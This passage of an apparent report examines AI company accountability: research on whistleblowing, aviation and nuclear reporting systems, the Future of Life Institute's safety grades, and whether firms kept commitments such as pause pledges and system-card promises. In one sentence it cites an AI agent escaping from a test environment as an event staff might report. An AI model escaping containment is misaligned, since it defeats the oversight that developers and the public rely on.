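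The same study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Its data ended only two years after Congress passed the law, so this is weak evidence against legal protection in general, but it is a reason not to assume that a new statute will quickly produce more reports.

Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive a larger share of any penalty than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, unless the penalties are very large. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which large rewards can do harm. In the model, a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting the defect outside the company is too high, the manager keeps quiet and nobody fixes it. This is a realistic danger at AI companies, which already restrict who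 knows about their most advanced models, but the model can't be used to estimate how large a reward would cause it.

Insiders may also help regulators after a case becomes known. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that companies paid larger fines and convicted individuals served longer sentences when a whistleblower was involved. Insiders may bring better evidence, or they may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds.

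### From the line manager to the regulator

Most people who raise a concern don't think of themselves as whistleblowers at first. They tell a manager, expect the manager to fix the problem, and try someone else if that fails. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) traces these attempts through notes on 1,000 calls to Public Concern at Work, a British advice line, in 2009 and 2010. In 868 of the calls, the caller had already raised the concern with someone.

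Of those 868 people, 484 raised their concern at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. About 60% of those who made a third attempt still did so inside the organisation, and the share going outside reached half only at the fourth attempt. People generally looked for a more independent listener each time. In 72% of cases the suspected wrongdoer held a higher position than the caller, which helps explain why telling the line manager was often not enough.

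Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge that their sample overrepresents failed reports, because people whose first report works have no reason to call an advice line. They also couldn't tell which callers were mistaken. The notes on each caller ended when that person stopped phoning, so some callers probably made further, unrecorded attempts to report.

In earlier surveys of Australian public employees, 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% stayed there. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went outside. Public employees in Australia may behave differently, but the contrast suggests that the famous cases are unusual. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites an intermediate figure from SEC data, in which three-quarters of the people who won the agency's rewards had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

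In the British cases, executives received more support, while unskilled workers suffered the most retaliation short of dismissal, according to Board Agenda. At each step, dismissal was about as common as formal measures such as demotion or suspension. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, later research for the British government, found that most of the whistleblowers who took part felt their employer had victimised them. People with bad experiences have more reason to take part in such research, so this finding can't be generalised to everyone who reports.

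### When more reports are a good sign

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. They were testing whether a high number of reports means that a company has many problems or that its staff trust it enough to report them. They used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US-listed companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's reporting tool.

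Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the internal reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and one with heavier use than five in six of its peers. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. It did not have more complaints to regulators, so internal reporting doesn't seem to have encouraged people to report externally.

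A hotline could reduce lawsuits by letting managers fix problems before they reach court. But honest, competent managers would probably attract more reports and also face fewer lawsuits for other reasons. The companies with more reports were more profitable and better governed, which fits this second explanation. Stubben and Welch adjusted for such differences where they could measure them, but no dataset records how honest a company's managers are. A firmer answer would need something closer to an experiment, such as companies promoting their hotlines at randomly chosen times.

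*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) used a laboratory experiment to test a reporting system in which the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as the paper says it usually is in practice. Almost nobody blew the whistle, and misconduct was more frequent than without the system. Participants in a laboratory risk far less than employees do, but the result suggests that a reporting system can do harm if the people it exposes face little punishment.

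Report counts can still help identify a system that staff rarely use. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest on record. At that rate, a company with 4,000 staff would receive 66 reports a year. If an AI company of that size disclosed only two, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether its staff knew about the channel or trusted it. They would learn little about AI safety from a count of 80, however, because more than half of the reports in Stubben and Welch's data concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination.

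### What AI staff have told researchers

Nobody has published a representative survey of whether staff at frontier AI companies feel able to raise safety concerns, so the available evidence comes from people who chose to talk.

AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing, though AIWI thought the system at one company might be working fairly well. Every insider AIWI had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower support group are likely to be unusually interested in the subject.

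AIWI has also collected whistleblowing cases from AI and the wider technology industry. ChandiniStensel, who works there, wrote that most of the people in these cases had raised their concern internally first and usually went outside the company after that failed. This matches the pattern at the British advice line, though a collection of known whistleblowers leaves out people who got a good answer from a manager.

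A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could provide better evidence. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns they know of, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. To keep out impostors, it also includes questions about details that only insiders should know. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

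The survey's precautions limit what those results can show. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work, so AIWI may not be able to tell whether a complaint is common across the industry or comes mainly from one company. AIWI also doesn't plan to compare companies. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer, and the most frightened may not answer, particularly if they notice that AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the same page where it describes monitoring metadata to detect fake responses.

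*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much more dramatic figure from a poll by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. These answers fit what former OpenAI staff have described. But "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. Someone who once chose not to criticise a colleague's exaggerated sales demonstration would count among the 82%. The poll is therefore weak evidence about how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic are keeping quiet about a serious danger.

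*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes worries that staff at leading AI companies shared privately for a government-commissioned report, including one person's account of a "lax approach to safety". This shows that some insiders were worried in early 2024, but not how many. Karanam, who read thousands of survey responses from AI researchers for a University College London project, found their concerns more varied and immediate than stories about extinction suggest. The survey covered what worries researchers, not whether they can say so at work.

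### Reporting systems in aviation and nuclear power

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. A pilot describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts phone her if they need more detail. They remove anything that could identify her, add the report to a public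 database, and send alerts about urgent hazards.

When the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it normally waives the penalty if she reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no other recent violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Many airlines also run a programme in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together and agree on corrections instead of discipline.

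The system clearly collects information that regulators would not otherwise get. The number of lives it has saved is much harder to estimate. Flying became far safer over the following decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. Nobody can use voluntary reports to calculate how often an error happens, because a rise in reports may mean more errors or more willingness to admit them.

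AI companies could copy the neutral recipient, the removal of names and the sharing of lessons between competitors. Keeping reporters anonymous would be harder, because there are few frontier developers and a description of an unusual model could identify the team that built it. The FAA's waiver would also help less, because an AI engineer mainly fears her employer, and no public agency can suspend her licence. The companies would have to promise not to punish her, as airlines do in the joint programmes.

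The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for its own experts to challenge an official decision they disagree with. An employee who can't resolve the matter informally can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who did not take part in the decision reviews her argument and reports to a senior manager. One panel member is chosen from names she suggests. The manager rules on the dispute and explains the ruling in writing. She can then appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners, and can ask the agency to make the file public. A separate procedure lets staff refuse to endorse a draft document and attach their reasons.

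Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the main procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that essential equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. His case shows that an employee can get a full answer to a technical objection, but not whether the agency considered the objection with an open mind. A fair panel will reject many objections because many are wrong, so the number that succeed is a poor measure of the procedure.

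### Concerns about lawful and uncertain dangers

Most of these studies concern fraud, abuse or broken safety rules, where an investigator can eventually establish what happened. An AI researcher may instead believe that a lawful release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If she is right, there is still a 95% chance that no disaster follows, and her colleagues may then conclude she was an alarmist.

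The findings about how people escalate concerns probably apply to the AI researcher anyway, because they don't depend on anyone having broken a law. She will most likely start with her manager and look for someone more independent if that fails. A British nurse can go on to a health regulator with the power to inspect a hospital, but the AI researcher may find that nobody beyond the company's board has both the expertise to assess her argument and the authority to delay the release.

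The findings about rewards apply much less well. A reward is a share of a penalty, and a lawful release produces no penalty. Even a clear breach of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million, so a 30% share, if California paid one, would be at most $300,000 per violation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Rewards would be more useful for securities fraud, where penalties are larger and the SEC already pays rewards.

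Researchers usually call whistleblowing effective if it stops the wrongdoing within a reasonable time. That test doesn't work for a disagreement about an uncertain risk, since the company may be right to go ahead. A better test is whether someone independent examined the employee's argument, answered it in writing and recorded what each side expected to happen. The nuclear regulator's procedure comes closest to this, and a company could adopt one like it without waiting for a new law or revealing trade secrets. Aviation's reporting system suits events that have already happened, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, because the employee can describe what she saw without persuading anyone of a forecast.

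## Scorecards by outside graders

Several outside groups publish grades comparing AI companies' safety practices. The broadest scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The Summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave no company more than a C+.

### How the institute made its Index

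The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent every company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's July RSP or OpenAI's October dismissals.

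Seven outside experts then graded the companies as volunteers. They include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on who controls the board.

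The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and so on down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It then appears to have rounded down when converting back to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although it is only 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, 0.02 short of a C+. (One passage in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ anyway.)

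The last column of the table is a separate score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | B- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
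| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | 0.5 |

Two of the ten indicators under "information sharing" concern technical documents. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) and a detailed specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, and xAI only some of its prompts. Other indicators cover incident reporting, voluntary codes and lobbying, so a company can lose marks for opposing a safety bill even if it publishes as much as its rivals.

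### The three whistleblowing indicators

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure.

The policy transparency indicator measures how much of a company's whistleblowing system outsiders can see. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Alibaba's public code of ethics describes parts of its system, as Google's and Meta's codes do, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. The institute reserves its highest tier for companies that also publish figures on reports and outcomes, and it cites no such figures for any of the nine.

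For the track-record indicator, the institute's staff list known cases and signs of how a company treats dissent. They note that Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches the order against promoting her book or disparaging Meta. Under Google DeepMind, they list an AI engineer who claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. They also include Alibaba's 2021 dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault.

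The institute's staff found no reported whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported incidents. A lack of reports is very weak evidence that a company treats its employees well. In its notes on best practice, the institute asks for stronger evidence, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it cites no such survey from any company.

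The remaining indicator, policy quality, is the only one of the three with a numerical score. The institute scored the policies itself and gave the results to the reviewers as evidence. It rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mainly from an international standard, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The items are grouped into five categories, and a company's total is the average of its category averages, so each category counts equally, regardless of how many items it has.

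### Working through the policy score

Anthropic's items give these category averages:

- reporting channels and coverage: 8.25
- protection from retaliation: 7
- investigations: 3
- system governance: 0
- provisions specific to AI safety: 10

These add up to 28.25, and dividing by five gives 5.65, which the institute rounds to 5.7.

Anthropic's zero for system governance lowers its score considerably. Without that category, its score would be 28.25 divided by four, or about 7.1. The category covers training, record-keeping, measures of effectiveness and outside certification. Only Meta scored above zero in it, with a 10 for training.

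The institute gives a zero wherever it has no information, so a zero may mean that a company does nothing or that it has not described what it does. Anthropic might have earned partial credit for promising internal and external reviews of how well it follows its policy. But a reporting system has a weakness if nobody outside the company can see its results, and the zero gives companies a reason to fix that.

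Google scored 5.6, slightly above OpenAI, without publishing a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute names its company survey as the source for Google's score. In 2026 Google answered only that nothing had changed since the previous year, so the score seems to rest on the institute's record of Google's 2025 answers. In 2025 Google had chosen the option saying that it "broadly" protects people who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. It received 10 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure. Yet it also appears to have answered that some of its agreements limit public disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with that protection.

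Anthropic had chosen the same option in 2025, before it published its policy. In 2026 the institute cited the published policy as its source and gave Anthropic a zero on the same item. A company can therefore score higher by describing its policy in a questionnaire than by letting graders read it. Google loses marks for secrecy on other items, which cover policy transparency and accessibility, but a score for quality should not reward it for keeping the text private.

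However, the institute did not accept all of Google's answers. Google appears to have claimed that it acknowledges reports within seven days and delivers a final outcome within 90. Google scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback.

OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting appears to be a mistake. This item covers whether an investigator and an anonymous reporter can exchange messages securely, which the Integrity Line in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows. If the item were scored 10, OpenAI's average for reporting channels would rise from about 8.4 (67/8) to about 9.6 (77/8). Its total would rise from 5.38 to 5.63, which rounds to 5.6, the same as Google's.

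Some of the printed averages also don't match the item scores. Google scores 10 on all four AI-specific items, but its printed category average is 9. Correcting it would raise Google's total to 5.8, above Anthropic's. The items for xAI average about 1.2, not the printed 1.0.

The order of the top three also depends on how much each item counts. The AI-specific category has four items and the reporting-channels category has eight, so each AI-specific item counts twice as much as a reporting-channels item. If all 29 items counted equally, Google and Anthropic would both score about 5.9 and OpenAI 5.8. Correcting the two-way reporting item as well would put OpenAI first with 6.2.

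This helps explain why AIWI, which supported the institute's research on these policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company while the Index placed it third. OpenAI lost most of the marks on two AI-specific items. The first covers protection for people who report deception or suppressed safety results. The second covers reports to AI safety bodies and regulators. OpenAI scored zero on the second, which seems harsh because its policy directs staff to the California Attorney General.

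The policy scores are good evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have described much fuller systems than the other five companies, but they are not reliable enough to show which of the leading three has the best policy.

### How the other scorecards compare

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is narrower than the Safety Index. It measures what developers disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest.

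One question asks a developer to name the five largest sources of data from its own products that it used to build the model, and another asks how it told users about this use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points for either, because the company disclosed nothing about them. Readers can check scores on specific questions like these more easily than a reviewer's overall impression of a company's governance.

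Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) treats the latest results as evidence of a decline, but the lower average alone does not establish one, because the researchers also changed what they measured. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they added indicators, made several existing ones harder to meet and included four companies for the first time, among them xAI and Midjourney. Adding two very low-scoring companies lowers the average even if no other company's score changes. A fair comparison would score only the companies in both editions, using the indicators that stayed the same.

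Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that fills in its own report can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss. The assessed models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also old by now, so the results are weak evidence of how much companies disclose about their models in late 2026.

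A high transparency score does not mean that a company is safe. A developer would still deserve the transparency points if it fully disclosed that it had not tested its model for anything dangerous. The Safety Index does not cover IBM, so it offers no check on IBM's first place.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, almost entirely testing what each company commits to in writing. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings of companies' risk management, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI called even the best of these "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. SaferAI updated its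 ratings again in July 2026.

The Safety Index grades for frameworks follow almost the same order as SaferAI's 2025 ratings, with a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI, a C for Google, a C- for Meta and a D for xAI. Google and Meta swap places, perhaps because both have since revised their frameworks. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI overlooked something important about a framework, those reviewers might well have too.

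On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman evaluated what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. He also ran AI Safety Claims, which covered what the companies said about safety. He last updated both in September 2025, so they are now useful mainly as history. A website run by one person can be as careful as an institute's report, but it depends on that person to keep it current. The institute used his list of published safety research for its existential safety domain and added newer work.

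### Objections and replies

The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A dishonest company could therefore get a better grade than a frank one. Still, companies sometimes give answers that make them look worse. OpenAI admitted in the survey that it has no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds the risk level at which its own framework bars deployment. It also said that outside testers finished their work only after broad internal use of the model had begun. Publishing the answers also helps, because an employee who knows that one is false can point to it.

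A related complaint is that scorecards reward paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use, and recommends the Index for comparing how suppliers govern themselves. The institute responds that it also counts benchmark results, lawsuits and the treatment of staff. Meta, for example, scored reasonably for policy quality but got a D+ for governance because reviewers objected to its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. But the Index can count only conduct that becomes known, and the institute accepts that it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

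The grades are hard to check because reviewers choose their own weights. The institute publishes the averages and some of the comments but keeps individual grades confidential. The averages can hide wide disagreement, since an A and an F produce the same average as two Cs.

There is still a good argument for using reviewers' judgement. The mechanical policy score put Google level with Anthropic, but the reviewers, who could consider Google's secrecy and its disputes with staff, gave Anthropic a B and Google a C-. The institute could keep using reviewers and still publish the spread of their grades in each domain without naming them.

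The institute's own campaigning is a more serious concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. Of the ten information-sharing indicators, one records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether the company's people endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can share plenty of information and still have a good reason to reject that ban.

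The institute chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". But one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that accused OpenAI in 2025 of using a lawsuit to intimidate critics. She may have graded OpenAI fairly, and as one of seven reviewers she had limited influence. Still, readers would find the grades easier to trust if reviewers did not grade companies their organisations were in dispute with.

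Bias of this kind would probably affect the grades more than the order of the leading companies. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B or an A for the same evidence. But Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, and in the sixth, risk assessment, it gets the same letter as OpenAI. OpenAI's letter is at least as good as Google's in every domain, and Google's is better than Meta's in every domain. Readers who think the existential safety domain is misguided can drop it without changing the top four. The order is less certain lower down, where Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by only 0.01.

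Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine open models independently. Mistral is partly right, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral had also not published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and releasing weights doesn't prevent it from publishing either.

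Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that growing participation "shows that they care". Companies may also answer because they lose marks if they don't. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

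## Checking particular promises against conduct

A company-wide grade combines so many judgements that it is hard to trace back to anything the company did. Checking a single promise is narrower and easier for someone else to repeat. The checker finds the exact words and their date, decides what would count as keeping them, and only then looks for public proof. She can reach one of four verdicts:

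- **Kept:** public evidence shows that the company did what it said.
- **Broken:** the promise applied, and the company did something else.
- **Changed before it applied:** the company rewrote the promise before the situation it covered arose.
- **Unverifiable:** the words are too vague to test, or only insiders can see the evidence.

Promises that a company later changes cause the most argument. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already have access to systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic could comply with the new standard on release day, but anyone who had relied on the old one got less than they expected.

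### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

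The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof. The companies had promised to protect the weights but had not promised to publish how, and a careful company might hide its defences from potential thieves. In most of these cases, it is therefore fairer to call the promise unverifiable than broken.

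Some of the wording was also hard to test. One commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying what would make a team empowered. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so a company without a model more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that the commitments did not yet apply to it. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

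High scores also need careful interpretation. The study excluded leaks and press reports, so a company couldn't lose points for a failure it had kept quiet about. Some companies would also have tested their models without promising to, so a kept promise may have changed nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and that companies report on each one, perhaps after six months.

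Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, makes it somewhat easier to check the company's promises against its conduct, because it matches the company's practices to the voluntary commitments they are meant to meet. But in the section on assessing risk, Anthropic writes that it "may employ" the techniques it lists, which leaves little to check.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. These commitments were easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, ran a public tracker. METR, which kept a list of published policies, counted 12 companies with one in December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai, two of the original signatories, broke the promise and still had no framework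 in June 2026.

xAI published a draft for the Paris summit that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August. A checker who recorded only whether xAI had a document by February would have missed the clearer failure in May.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

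OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's problem over four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

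Readers could easily take the percentage to mean more than it did. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Taken literally, it promised 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company used 500 units in 2026, five units would be 1% of that year's total. Someone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its computing power would expect 100 units that year.

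Sam Altman restated the pledge more broadly in the summer of 2024, after senators had asked about it. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original pledge covered only research on controlling superhuman AI. The new wording could include work OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT.

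OpenAI disbanded the team within a year and, if Fortune's sources are right, failed to give it what it had promised. It could still argue that the four years do not end until July 2027 and that other teams have continued the work. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it has used for alignment research since 2023 and what it counted, but it has not done so.

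### System cards that came late

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish safety reports for all significant new models within the commitments' scope, but the text set no deadline for the reports. Three companies later released models before publishing system cards for them, or without any system card, and each case raised a different question about what the promise covered.

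Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. A breach is hard to prove because the commitments include public transparency but don't mention model cards or release dates. Still, calling the release experimental is a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model.

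OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This is a reasonable defence if the company had already assessed a more capable model, but OpenAI itself judged that GPT-4.1 was not frontier. It could not use the same defence for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which it launched in February about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

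xAI had the weakest case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, called it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay publicly. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the charge against it rests on the looser Seoul wording. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a report by the day a developer releases a new frontier model, and companies have much less room for these arguments in California.

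### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, contained the best-known pledge to stop. The pledge, which made no exception for what competitors were doing, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026. The company argues there that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

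Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". When it announced the new version, the company also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help. It replaced the old pledge with an offer of more disclosure, including a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviews.

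According to Axios, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". They said all four had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause. Chris Painter of METR warned in Time of a "frog-boiling" effect at Anthropic, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

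Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company. For measures that would hurt a company and be ineffective if it acted alone, AI Lab Watch recommends that the company commit to act if all other frontier developers do the same, and explain how they could assure it that they will. Outsiders could check whether that condition had been met, but they can't check whether Anthropic's leaders believe they are ahead.

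As far as outsiders know, Anthropic changed its 2023 pledge before any of its models triggered it. The change is harder to defend under the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for a race, and in July 2026 Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was meeting or working towards. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may take competitors into account, but a threshold that rises whenever a rival moves ahead would hardly limit anyone.

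OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead requires sufficient safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

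The 2023 text might not have stopped Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026. The old score measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new rating measures what the model can do before safeguards are applied, so OpenAI could have argued that its safeguards brought Astra down to an acceptable score. When a company changes its scale as well as its rule, outsiders can no longer tell whether it would have kept the original promise.

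Google DeepMind made looser commitments from the start. In its 2024 framework, it said that if a model approached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either "put on hold further deployment or development" or introduce additional protocols. In a 2025 revision, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

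### Failures the companies reported, and a shelved model

Companies sometimes report breaking their own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed, and judged that the delay had posed little risk. A small admission like this does a company almost no harm, but it suggests that someone was checking the company's conduct against the policy.

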